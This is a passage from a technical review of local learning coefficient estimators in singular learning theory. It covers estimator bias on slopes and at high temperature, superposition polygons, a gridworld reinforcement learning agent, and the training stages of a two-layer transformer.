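Suppose the loss at a checkpoint is δ higher than at the bottom of a nearby basin, and the pull is weak enough for the chain to settle into that basin. The sampled losses then average about λ/t above the bottom, where t again stands for nβ. Because the estimator subtracts the checkpoint's own loss, it returns λ − tδ instead of λ. With λ = 50 and t = 1,000, a δ of 0.05 brings the estimate down to zero.

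*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on networks trained to satisfy differential equations, takes a negative estimate to mean that the checkpoint is not a minimum. But a positive estimate may mean only that λ is larger than tδ.

Hoogland and colleagues are not surprised that the estimator works near a minimum, but they would have expected chains started far from one to drift toward lower loss. In practice, a strong enough pull toward the starting point gave them stable estimates throughout training, and Chen and colleagues had earlier obtained sensible-looking curves from a toy model. However, the stability of the estimates does not establish what they measure.

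Their tentative explanation, which draws on the biologist C. H. Waddington's ideas about development, is that training may keep the network in a slowly moving equilibrium. The estimator would then return the LLC of a different loss function whose gradient is zero at the current checkpoint. They leave identifying this function to future work.

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) break a distribution of text into patterns of different strengths, called modes, which can be as simple as a particular pair of adjacent tokens. Dropping the weak modes leaves an "effective" distribution. They prove that λ̂ is nearly the same for both distributions if the model's gradients and log-probabilities hardly respond to the difference between them. For a network that has not begun to learn the rare patterns, they suggest, λ̂ would describe the loss on text without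 those patterns, and the checkpoint could be close to a minimum of that simpler loss.

This explanation probably works better for pauses in training than for the periods of rapid learning between them. If the gradients hardly depend on the missing patterns, the two losses have nearly the same gradient at the checkpoint. A checkpoint on a steep slope of the actual loss is therefore also on a steep slope of the simpler one, so it isn't a minimum of either. Chen and Murfet argue that their condition is plausible because networks struggle to learn fine distinctions before they have learned coarse ones.

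### A slope with no curvature

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what happens on a pure slope. Let x be the displacement from the checkpoint, and let the loss be L₀ + g·x, where g is a constant gradient. The surface is a tilted plane with no curvature and no minimum, so it has no LLC. The sampler draws x with density proportional to

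exp(−t g·x − ‖x‖²/(2h²)),

where h is the localization radius, equal to 1/√γ in the earlier notation. Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian centred at −th²g, with standard deviation h in every direction. The chain slides downhill until the pull balances the slope. At that point the average loss is th²‖g‖² below the checkpoint's, so the usual estimator returns

−t²h²‖g‖².

The variance of the loss under the same Gaussian is h²‖g‖². An alternative estimator, which multiplies this variance by t², returns

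+t²h²‖g‖².

The two estimators give answers of equal size and opposite sign for a surface that has no LLC, and doubling the localization radius h quadruples both. Away from a minimum, an estimate therefore reflects the radius as well as the surface, and it is incomplete if reported without the radius.

Hoogland and colleagues used t = 21.7 and γ = 100 for their two-layer language model, so h is 0.1 and t²h² is about 4.7. On a plane with a gradient of norm 1, the estimate would be −4.7, and with norm 2 it would be −19. In a real network, upward curvature weakens the effect because the chain does not slide as far. But gradients change during training, so the effect can change the shape of the estimate's curve over training as well as its height. If the gradient norm fell from 2 to 0.5, the estimate could rise by as much as 18 with no change in degeneracy.

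### Estimating from the variance

*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) introduced the alternative estimator, which uses the variance of the loss. "Real log canonical threshold" is another name for the learning coefficient. The usual estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, which is the wrong value to subtract if the checkpoint is not a minimum. The alternative needs no baseline because adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged.

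The variance of the sampled loss depends on λ because the average sampled loss near a minimum is about L\* + λ/t, where L\* is the loss at the minimum. For a density of the form exp(−tL), the variance of L equals the rate at which the average of L falls as t increases. Differentiating λ/t therefore gives a variance of λ/t², and multiplying by t² recovers λ. Imai proved that, under the theory's usual conditions, this estimator converges to the learning coefficient as the sample size n grows, with an error of order 1/√(log n).

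Watanabe proposed a related method in 2013, which samples at two temperatures and divides the difference in average loss by the difference in 1/t. Imai's variance estimator is the limit of this method as the two temperatures approach each other. Imai tested both on a mixture of two Gaussians whose coefficient is known to be 0.75, with 1,000 simulations at each sample size. Imai's estimator averaged 0.835 with 50 observations and 0.764 with 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 in both cases. Watanabe's method had a standard deviation of 0.89 at 1,000 observations when the temperatures were close together, but did about as well as Imai's when they were further apart.

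Imai computed the loss over all the data, but people working with large networks usually compute it on minibatches. Minibatch noise averages out of a mean but adds to a variance, and the factor t² then magnifies this error. To correct for it, Cai computes the loss on N separate minibatches at each sampled set of weights. Cai estimates the noise from the spread among those N losses and subtracts the corresponding amount from the variance of their averages across samples. Cai proves that the result is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the noise-free losses along the path the chain took, even if the chain has not converged. The N minibatches must be independent of those that steer the chain.

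The correction makes a large difference on the loss u², for which λ = 1/2. Cai set t to 10,000, used 64 evaluations per state and added noise with standard deviation 0.002 to each. This noise adds 10⁸ × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the estimate. The uncorrected estimate was 6.83 and the corrected one was 0.58, close to the 0.55 that the sampler should give at that step size. The correction does not affect the slope term or any error in the sampling.

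### Five digit classifiers

Cai then trained five small networks from different seeds to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Training lasted 100 epochs (passes through the training images), and Cai ran five chains at every checkpoint. The averages over the five networks were as follows.

| Epoch | Training loss | Usual estimate | Raw variance estimate | Share due to noise | Corrected variance estimate |
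|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 55.1% | 1,385 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 801 | 77.5% | 180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 559 | 59.2% | 228 |

In all five networks, the corrected variance fell by 86–88%, reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, and then rose by 28–39%. The raw variance still fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five, because the noise shrank faster than the corrected variance grew.

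The usual estimate was negative through epoch 8 on average, and it rose both before and after epoch 40. The corrected curve has one turning point, and the other two have none. Cai also recomputed the usual estimate from the same samples with different baselines. The curve fell in both periods when the baseline was the lowest loss on the chain's path or the lowest on the path from the final checkpoint, so the choice of baseline alone determined whether the curve rose or fell.

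To see whether the turn depended on the radius, Cai repeated the measurement at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with half, twice and four times the original radius. The corrected estimate fell and then rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius. The exception was at the largest radius, where the raw variance also rose on average. At epoch 40, the values ranged from about 65 at the smallest radius to 840 at the largest.

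The turn is therefore reproducible, but it may not reflect a change in degeneracy. When Cai subtracted the part of each loss that the gradient at the checkpoint accounts for, the late rise disappeared, though two of the five networks still showed one at the original radius. This subtraction does not cleanly isolate curvature, because the subtracted part and the remainder are strongly correlated along the path. Even so, Cai does not treat the curve as an LLC and calls it a diagnostic tied to a particular radius.

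This is a single-author preprint about one small architecture on an easy task. Cai did not compare the turn with any mechanistic finding, so nobody knows whether the networks began computing something different around epoch 40. The experiment supports the claim that the choice of estimator can change the apparent stages much better than it supports the claim that these networks have a stage boundary there.

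Its strongly negative early estimates also depend on the temperature. Cai used t = 10,000, the same order of magnitude as the theory's n/log n, which is about 5,450 for 60,000 training images. On a pure slope the error grows as t², so at the language model's t of 21.7, the same slope and radius would produce an error about 212,000 times smaller.

### The temperature discrepancy

For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues drew minibatches from a dataset of 13 million samples. Watanabe's choice, β = 1/log n, would give nβ = n/log n, or about 794,000. They instead replaced n with the minibatch size of 100, which gives 100/log 100 = 21.7. This is lower by a factor of about 36,600. For their regression transformer they used 66.7, where n/log n would be about 75,600. (Their stated rule would give 148 for its minibatches of 1,024.)

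The practical reason is that a larger nβ requires a smaller step size to keep the chain stable. If the step size shrank by a factor of 36,600, a chain would need that many times more steps to move as far in a flat direction, which means more than seven million steps per chain instead of 200. Hoogland and colleagues add that gradient noise would start to dominate the injected noise, so they would also need larger minibatches.

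Chen and Murfet cite Watanabe's theorem on β = β₀/log n to justify other temperatures, but that theorem keeps β₀ fixed as n grows. For the language model, β₀ is about 0.000027. If nβ depends only on the minibatch size, β₀ shrinks as the dataset grows, and the theorem no longer guarantees that λ̂ approaches the LLC. Consistent with this, Hoogland and colleagues found that beyond a certain size, enlarging the dataset hardly changed the estimates.

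At t = 21.7, an estimate of 100, which is within the range plotted for this model, means that the sampled weights have an average loss 4.6 higher than the checkpoint's. For comparison, guessing uniformly among the model's 5,000 tokens gives a loss of 8.5. At t = 794,000, the same estimate would mean a rise of only 0.00013. The LLC describes the limit in which the rise goes to zero, and the language-model estimates are made very far from that limit. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that if nβ is too small, the chain may cross into other basins, in which case the estimate is no longer local.

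A strong pull guards against this, but at such a high temperature it also suppresses most of what should count toward the LLC. A direction in which the loss is quadratic with second derivative c should contribute 1/2, but with the pull included it contributes tc/(2(tc + γ)). If c = 0.1 and γ = 100, this is about 0.01 at t = 21.7 and 0.499 at t = 794,000. At t = 21.7, a direction needs a second derivative of about 4.6 to contribute even half of what it should. Chen and Murfet's theorem requires tc to be less than γ in every direction, so it applies only where every quadratic direction contributes less than half of what it should.

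For these reasons, the absolute values are not LLCs, and comparing them with d/2 or with estimates made at another temperature makes little sense. When tc is much smaller than γ, the contribution is approximately tc/(2γ), which is proportional to the curvature, although the LLC should not be. But the estimates measure more than curvature. In the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues found that λ̂ kept rising for a while after step 20,000 as the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian fell.

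Comparisons along one curve are more robust, since the estimates at every checkpoint use the same temperature, pull and chain length. Multiplying all the estimates by a constant would not move a plateau or turn a rise into a fall. Hoogland and colleagues also reset the random seed at each checkpoint, so every chain uses the same sequence of minibatches and noise. This smooths the curve without changing its overall shape.

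Changing the temperature alters how much each direction contributes to the estimate, so it does more than rescale the curve. Hoogland and colleagues plot a temperature sweep for only one checkpoint of the regression transformer, which cannot show whether the stage boundaries would move at other temperatures. The gradient's effect on the estimate also varies between checkpoints. Recomputing the whole curve at several temperatures and radii, and recording the full-data gradient norm at each checkpoint, would show which of the curve's turns persist across these settings.

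## Small systems whose solutions are known: superposition and a gridworld agent

A turn in the LLC curve is easier to interpret when we know which solutions the network can reach and can check which one it has reached. The toy model of superposition allows both. It has 18 parameters and must store six features in two dimensions, and a drawing of its weights shows which features it has stored. Nelson Elhage and others introduced the model in 2022 to study superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions.

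### Six features in a plane

The input x is a list of six numbers, one for each feature. In the version that Chen and colleagues analysed, exactly one feature is active at a time, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the six numbers into two, then estimates the original six from those two. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2×6 matrix and b holds six biases. The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

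Each column of W is an arrow in the plane. When feature i is active with value x, output j is ReLU((Wᵢ·Wⱼ)x + bⱼ), which should equal x if j = i and 0 otherwise. An arrow of length 1 with a bias of 0 reproduces its own feature perfectly. It also leaves the other outputs at zero if their arrows are at least 90° away, because the dot product is then zero or negative. The plane has room for four arrows at right angles, so a network can reproduce four features without error and ignore the other two. This solution, called the 4-gon, has a loss of 0.111.

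With a fifth arrow, neighbouring arrows must be less than 90° apart, so they interfere. In the regular 5-gon the arrows are 72° apart and 1.17 long, so a fully active feature adds 0.42 to its neighbour's output. A bias of −0.28 reduces this to 0.14, and removes it when the feature's value is below about two thirds. The network now distorts all five features slightly, but it fails to represent only one other, and the total loss falls.

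Chen and colleagues proved that these polygons are critical points of the loss, where its gradient is zero. They catalogued 18 families of critical points for six features. Some families differ only in how the network treats a feature it ignores. It can output zero for that feature, or it can use a positive bias of 1/12 to always output the feature's average value. A plus sign marks the second option, as in 5⁺-gon.

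| Solution | Arrow length | Bias of stored features | Loss | Exact LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 1 | 0 | 0.1111 | none derived |
| 5-gon | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Near these solutions the loss is a sum of squares, so the LLC is exactly half the number of parameters that affect it. At the 6-gon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so the LLC is 17/2 = 8.5. At the 5-gon, the sixth feature has a negative bias that keeps its output at zero. Small changes to that bias and to the two coordinates of the feature's arrow don't affect the loss, which removes three more parameters from the count and gives 14/2 = 7. At the 5⁺-gon, the sixth bias must be exactly 1/12 and the sixth arrow must have length zero, so these three parameters count again.

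Counting does not work for the 4-gons because their arrows are exactly 90° apart, which puts them at the threshold where a ReLU begins to respond. The loss is not analytic there, and the theory requires it to be. Chen and colleagues relied on sampling estimates for these solutions and used a local learning coefficient of 5 for the 4⁺-gon.

### The Bayesian transition from five to six

Moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon raises λ by 1.5 and lowers the loss by 0.02055. If only the two leading terms of the free energy are counted, the two shapes have equal free energy when n / log n = 73, at about 445 examples. But the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, so it gives lower density to the 6-gon, which has longer arrows and larger biases. When Chen and colleagues included this difference, the predicted crossing moved to 601 examples.

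They tested the prediction by sampling the posterior with the No-U-Turn sampler, a Markov chain method, using ten datasets at each of a range of sample sizes. They sorted the sampled networks by the number of corners of the figure enclosing the arrows and by the number of positive biases. The 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples. With only five features, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, also as predicted. The 4⁺-gon never held most of the posterior in that case, although it has a lower loss than the 4-gon.

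This is very direct confirmation of the theory in a neural network, but it covers a limited range of sample sizes. Below 400 examples, many samples lay far from any known solution and the sorting became unreliable. At 4,000 examples, the chains got stuck where they started. The agreement also depends on leaving out a factor of ½, which Chen and colleagues include in their likelihood but omit from their loss values. With the ½, their equation would put the crossing near 1,316 examples, but the sampled transition fits the version without it.

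### Gradient descent on the same model

Chen and colleagues then trained the network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on 1,000 examples, starting near a 4-gon so the run would pass through solutions with high loss. The loss had long plateaus, which matched the catalogued critical points, separated by abrupt drops. At each drop, λ̂ jumped up. They call the two curves "opposing staircases". In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100 and again found plateaus at the catalogued losses, with higher λ̂ at lower losses.

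In this model, the jumps in λ̂ coincide with changes in what the network stores. However, the loss dropped at the same moments, so it would have revealed the same boundaries. The estimates were also rough. Chen and colleagues used one set of sampler settings for whole runs, and λ̂ came out negative at the most degenerate 4-gons, though they argue that the ranking was still correct.

Gradient descent went from some 4-gons to others with more working outputs, from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon, and from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon. Chen and colleagues never saw it go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, one of the clearest transitions in the posterior. The 6-gon dominates the posterior at n = 1,000, yet the transitions they observed in networks trained on 1,000 examples all ended at solutions that store five features or fewer.

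### Why the two kinds of transition can differ

The theory describes how the Bayesian posterior changes with the number of examples, n, and gives no way to convert training steps into examples. At each n the posterior covers all of parameter space, so it can shift from one region to another however far apart they are. Gradient descent instead moves a single set of weights downhill on a fixed dataset, and if a ridge of high loss separates those weights from a better solution, they may never reach it.

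The two processes share the critical points. A region can hold a large part of the posterior only if it contains parameters with locally low loss, and gradient descent slows down wherever the gradient is close to zero. This explains why both visit the same polygons, but not why they would do so in the same order. Chen and colleagues say that no necessary relation exists. They propose, as the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also comes to prefer the second over the first at some sample size.

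The hypothesis rules out training transitions that lower both the loss and λ, since these would ordinarily have no Bayesian counterpart. Chen and colleagues found no such transitions, but their analysis was inconclusive for two of the transitions between 4-gons. Those two crossings would fall at very small n, where the prior and other bounded terms matter as much as the terms the theory describes. Even the crossing from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon comes at about 380 examples, just inside the range where they distrust their own samples.

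A counterpart in this sense can be very minor. According to the free energy formula, the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon at about 1,600 examples. By then the 6-gon outweighs the 5-gon by more than 100 million to one, so the 5-gon and 5⁺-gon swap ranks while both hold a negligible share of the posterior. The posterior as a whole never moves from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, yet in gradient descent that transition is the last step of the observed sequence.

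The staircases have another possible explanation that does not involve a posterior. In deep linear networks, gradient descent tends to pass close to a series of saddle points with falling loss, learning one more direction of the target after each. These dynamics, which a 2021 paper by Arthur Jacot and others named "saddle-to-saddle", also produce plateaus, sudden drops and solutions of growing complexity. Chen and colleagues think singular learning theory may provide a general account that includes the linear results as a special case. Their experiments are compatible with that, but they do not distinguish training that tracks the Bayesian posterior from training that simply descends past saddles.

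### A re-test with twenty seeds

Chen and colleagues illustrated their argument mainly with individual runs. Besides the run that opens the paper, their appendix shows seven runs with a transition from 30 seeds, even though they had chosen the starting point to encourage transitions. In 2026 a researcher re-tested the toy model and reported a similar rate on an online forum, with about a quarter of 20 seeds with identical settings showing the textbook plateau followed by a jump. The post is not peer reviewed and gives no sampler settings or error bars.

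The jump in the re-test was a rise in the effective rank of W from about 1.81 to 2.00. Effective rank measures how evenly the weights use the two available dimensions. This rise differs from the polygon transitions. The arrows of a regular polygon spread equally in all directions, so the 4-gon, 5-gon and 6-gon all have an effective rank of exactly 2. A network could therefore go from storing four features to storing five and have the same effective rank before and after.

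λ̂ was higher at clean jumps than at randomly chosen points of the same run. This supports the LLC, but only about five runs had such a jump, and it came late in training. If λ̂ drifts upward over a run, it will be higher at any late point than at most random points, even without a jump. A fair comparison would subtract the drift first.

The researcher's main objection is to the claim that drift in the LLC tracks the formation of circuits. At a sparsity of 0.3, where sparsity is the probability that a feature is zero, the network stores exactly two features, with no superposition and no jump. Yet λ̂ drifted about three times as far as it did at 0.7, the standard setting, and the post presents this as a refutation of the claim.

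It refutes that claim if the numbers hold up, but dividing training into stages by plateaus is a different method. Suppose λ̂ climbs steadily from 5 to 35 in one run, while in another it stays at 5 for a while, then jumps to 15 and stays there. The first run has three times the drift of the second, but the method relies on finding a rise between two flat periods, which only the second run has. A clear plateau, rise and second plateau at sparsity 0.3, with no change in the stored features, would be evidence against the method. The post reports how far λ̂ moved at that setting, but not the shape of the curve.

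Some of the difference in drift may also come from the data. If active features are uniform between 0 and 1, the mean square of a feature is 0.7/3 at sparsity 0.3, which is 2.3 times its value of 0.3/3 at sparsity 0.7. Larger inputs make the loss more sharply curved. When the sampler's pull is strong, λ̂ is roughly proportional to curvature, so a large part of the threefold difference could come from the inputs rather than from what the network learns. Comparisons within one run do not have this problem.

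Large drift still makes the plateau method hard to use in practice. It can hide a small step, and a temporary slowing of the drift can look like a plateau. Anyone applying the method to a new network therefore needs a control run in which nothing of interest forms.

The finding about timing is harder to answer. The researcher found that features emerged early, around step 700, but the measurable effect on λ̂ came with the late jump in rank. If so, the estimate missed the point when the network first acquired its features, which most people would want such an instrument to detect. This may be because the loss is still falling steeply early in training, and the slope's effect on λ̂ could hide a rise. Repeating the measurement with several localization strengths would show whether a signal near step 700 is missing or only masked.

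### Replacing loss with regret

Both studies of the toy model concern a network that learns from correct answers. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns by acting, receiving rewards, and adjusting its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. The regret G(w) replaces the loss, and is the difference between the best achievable average return and the average return of the policy with parameters w.

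A posterior normally needs a likelihood, which rewards do not provide. Elliott and colleagues instead use a principle from control theory that makes probability proportional to exp(−cost). With regret as the cost, the density at w is proportional to exp(−nβGₙ(w))φ(w), where n is the number of episodes the agent has seen and Gₙ is the regret estimated from them.

Older versions of the policy generated most of the episodes used to estimate G(w), so Elliott and colleagues weight each episode by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. For example, an episode counts double if the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded actions. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, leaving only the policies' action probabilities. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of G(w).

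They then prove a free energy formula of the usual form, with regret in place of loss and λ defined from the geometry of the regret. The proof assumes, roughly, that luck can never give an agent more than the best policy would get on average from the same starting position. This assumption holds when each move has a fixed effect, but it fails in many games of chance.

The prediction is that training moves from simple, high-regret policies to complex, low-regret ones, with λ̂ rising at each transition. This follows only for the posterior, and Elliott and colleagues describe its relation to gradient descent as an open problem.

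### Cheese in the corner

Elliott and colleagues' test environment is a square grid of 121 open cells surrounded by walls. A mouse starts in a random cell, moves one cell at a time, and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a piece of cheese. A discount factor γ, set to 0.98 in the main experiment, makes the reward smaller the longer the mouse takes. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the other 60%. The agent was a convolutional network that received the whole grid as input. Because there are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, they could calculate the exact regret of any policy.

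Three main phases were identified by comparing the network's policy directly with idealized ones, without using the LLC. In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese is. In phase 2, it heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if it lies on the way. In phase 3, it takes a shortest path to the cheese. These phases describe behaviour, so agreement between them and λ̂ doesn't establish that λ̂ tracks the network's internal parts.

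Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC in 25 networks with different seeds, using a version of SGLD with adaptive step sizes and nβ = 1,000. The estimate, λ̂, is nβ times the average rise in regret during sampling, so dividing it by 1,000 gives that rise.

| Phase | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation | Average rise in regret during sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 | 5.7 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 126.2 | 47.0 | 0.126 |
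| 3 | 328.7 | 85.2 | 0.329 |

The means rose as predicted, and λ̂ rose rapidly at the transitions while the regret dropped. The size of the weights increased steadily throughout training, so measuring weight growth alone would not have shown the phases. Elliott and colleagues chose this combination of settings because it gave the most runs with two transitions. Under some other combinations, training skipped phase 2.

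The last column is a reason for caution about what the phase 3 estimate measures. The ideal phase 2 policy, which heads for the corner wherever the cheese is, misses the cheese in about 71% of random placements, and this lowers its average return by roughly 0.37. The policies sampled around a phase 3 network were therefore almost as bad on average, so the sampling was far from the limit that defines the LLC.

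Regret also has a maximum, unlike the usual loss for classifiers. An agent that performs badly has less return to lose when the sampler disturbs its weights, which by itself lowers λ̂ in the early phases and could help produce opposing staircases. Elliott and colleagues warn that a chain can drift to generic policies. They found that λ̂ was not a linear function of regret in the 23 runs that showed all three phases (p < 0.0001), and the estimates were well below the ceiling that the maximum regret imposes. The effect probably does not account for the whole staircase, but a nonlinear relation between λ̂ and regret could still explain part of it.

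Within phases, λ̂ often declined slowly while the policy and the regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as gradient descent finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. Here λ̂ detects a change that regret does not, but nobody has examined the internals of these networks to see what became simpler.

The timing of the transitions also tests the Bayesian analogy, since a larger gain in return should make the posterior change phase earlier. When future rewards count for less, dawdling reduces the return more, and the agents did leave phase 1 sooner. Elliott and colleagues also reason that more random placements should increase the incentive to leave phase 1. But in their fitted formula for the time from phase 1 to phase 2, raising the share of random placements from 0.4 to 0.6 delays the transition by about 138 gradient steps.

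### Looking only at the corner

Agents in phases 2 and 3 perform equally well when the cheese is in the corner, so testing them only there cannot show whether an agent's goal is the corner or the cheese. Elliott and colleagues connect this to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. They estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where both policies have zero regret, to see whether the estimate λ̂ would still change at the transition.

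The move from phase 2 to phase 3 was "frequently visible" as a spike in λ̂ or a sudden change in its slope. But the estimates varied far more, both within runs and between seeds, than those made with the full mix of episodes. An earlier version of the paper claimed without qualification that the LLC detects transitions the loss does not show. The current wording fits the plots of individual runs better, but Elliott and colleagues do not report how many transitions an observer would have found without knowing where to look.

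The plateau method might also fail to mark a boundary at a spike, because a spike is not a step between two plateaus. The regret showed no change only because the measurement left out most of the cheese's positions. Over all placements, it fell sharply at the same transition. The result suggests that the weights' response to corner episodes can partly reflect what the agent learned from the other episodes. The agent never switched to a new policy in these runs without a change in its overall regret, so the experiment could not test whether λ̂ would reveal such a switch.

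## A two-layer language model: five stages and the induction circuit

Nobody has a list of the solutions a language model can reach, like the list of polygons for the toy model of superposition. But by 2022, researchers had worked out how the induction circuit operates in small transformers. In this circuit, attention heads in two layers together continue repeated text. If the stages of an LLC curve correspond to changes in what a network computes, some of the boundaries between stages should fall when this circuit forms.

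Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a correspondence in a language model with about 3 million parameters in their preprint *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

### A transformer with attention only

The model has two layers, each with eight attention heads. At each position, a head spreads its attention over the positions up to and including that one and copies information from those that receive the most. Ordinary transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately. Hoogland and colleagues left these out, as earlier studies of the induction circuit had done.

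The researchers trained the model on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of documents. To keep the model small, they cut the vocabulary of the GPT-2 tokenizer from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000, so many common words take several tokens ("Linux" becomes L, in and ux). Training ran for 50,000 steps, each on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 5 billion tokens in a single pass. They saved the weights every 10 steps and did most of their analysis on every tenth copy.

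About 84% of the model's 3,355,016 parameters convert tokens and positions into vectors, or vectors back into tokens. The induction circuit involves four attention heads of about 33,000 weights each, or about 4% of all the parameters. Because the estimate λ̂ covers every weight at once, the effect of the circuit's formation on it is mixed with the effects of whatever else training is changing at the time.

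The loss is the prediction error averaged over every position in each sequence. These predictions depend on overlapping stretches of text, but the theory assumes independent examples. When Hoogland and colleagues replaced their regression transformer's loss with one that meets this assumption, the ranking of the checkpoints stayed the same.

### How the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence

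Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens D, urs and ley, and D appears again later. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At the position of urs, it adds the information that the preceding token was D. When D appears again, an induction head in the second layer attends to the position carrying this information and copies urs forward, which raises the probability of urs as the next token. The circuit can also continue sequences that never occurred in training, because it doesn't store the pair D and urs in its weights.

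The two heads can cooperate only if the second one reads what the first one writes. The model keeps a vector for each position, and every head writes to some directions of this vector and reads from others. Nelson Elhage and others, who analysed the circuit in 2021, used the term K-composition for the case in which one head's output affects the keys of a later head. Keys are the vectors a head searches through when it decides where to attend. K-composition has a score that depends on the weights alone:

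‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

Here the matrix W_OV determines what the first head writes, and W_QK determines how the second head matches positions. The score is higher when the second head reads from the directions the first head writes to. Computing it requires no text, so it can reveal a connection between two heads before either visibly affects the model's predictions.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and others connected the circuit to in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts without changing the weights. They also supplied two of the scores that Hoogland and colleagues later used to check the stages.

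### From a curve to a list of stages

To find stage boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues look for plateaus in the curve of λ̂ over training. Their procedure has these steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the estimates. This is a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through noisy points.
2. Calculate the slope of the smooth curve with respect to log t, where t is the training step.
3. Mark a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero, which happens at a peak or a trough.
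4. Where the curve flattens between two rises without quite becoming level, mark a boundary if the slope is below a chosen tolerance and is closer to zero than at neighbouring points.

The logarithm compensates for the slowing of training. In this model λ̂ rose by 22.5 in the second stage and by 8.62 in the fourth. That is about 4.0 and 1.0 per thousand steps, but 11.4 and 12.4 per unit of log t. In the last stage, the rate was only 0.05 per thousand steps. With ordinary time on the axis and a fixed tolerance, a long period late in training could be mistaken for a single plateau.

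Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the boundaries: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of t or log t, and the tolerance. The slope with respect to log t is t times the slope with respect to t, so for a given smooth curve both are zero at the same peaks and troughs. The third stage, where λ̂ falls, starts at a peak and ends at a trough, so its boundaries do not depend on the tolerance. The other two boundaries lie between rising stages and may depend on it.

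Smoothing is the greater risk for the third stage, which lasts only 2,000 steps, or 0.27 units of log t. Enough smoothing would remove the dip and merge the second, third and fourth stages into one long rise, perhaps with a flatter stretch in the middle. Checkpoint spacing matters most at the start of training, because an interval of 100 steps is 11% of elapsed training at step 900 but less than 1% at step 17,000.

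With these settings fixed, the procedure requires no further judgement and no knowledge of what the network is learning. But the sampler's temperature and the strength of its pull toward the trained weights can change the shape of the curve before the procedure begins.

### The five stages

The procedure divided the run as follows. The last column lists what Hoogland and colleagues found with measures that do not use the LLC.

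| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in λ̂ | Independent measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigram score reaches its best value at the end of the stage |
| 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Positional embedding becomes useful; n-gram scores rise |
| 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token scores of two first-layer heads start to rise |
| 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads start to rise; in-context learning score improves |
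| 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

In the toy model of superposition, the loss dropped abruptly at each transition, so the LLC was not needed to locate one. Hoogland and colleagues report that many of the language model's stages are not visible in the loss. If the stage boundaries are real, the LLC estimate provides information that the loss curve does not.

The first two stages account for about 85% of the net rise in λ̂. The third and fourth, in which the induction circuit forms, account for about 12%. Judged only by the size of these changes, the circuit's formation would look like a minor event in this training run.

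### Stage 1: pairs of tokens

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. A model that uses only the current token does best by predicting each next token with the frequency at which it follows the current one in the training data. The bigram score is the cross-entropy between these frequencies and the model's predictions, and its lowest possible value is the entropy of the frequencies. Hoogland and colleagues averaged the score over 5,000 fixed contexts.

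The score reached its minimum at the boundary between the first two stages, only 0.3 nats above that limit. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) It then rose, as expected once the model starts to use more of the text and its predictions depart from the bigram frequencies. This is a good match, because the minimum identifies a point in training that anyone can compare with the LLC boundary.

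It also fits the proposal that a plateau in λ̂ marks a point where the network has nearly solved a simpler problem. In their 2024 preprint, Hoogland and colleagues offered the working hypothesis that, at a boundary, part of the model is at a critical point for part of the data. Bigrams are the easiest case for this hypothesis because the simpler problem has a known best solution, and the network came close to it. The later boundaries have no known best solution to compare the network with.

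The plateau may be less prominent in ordinary language models. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that their model's small vocabulary contributes to the plateau, because each bigram is much rarer when the vocabulary is larger. They expect the strength of the bigram stage to depend on vocabulary size.

### Stage 2: positions and longer sequences

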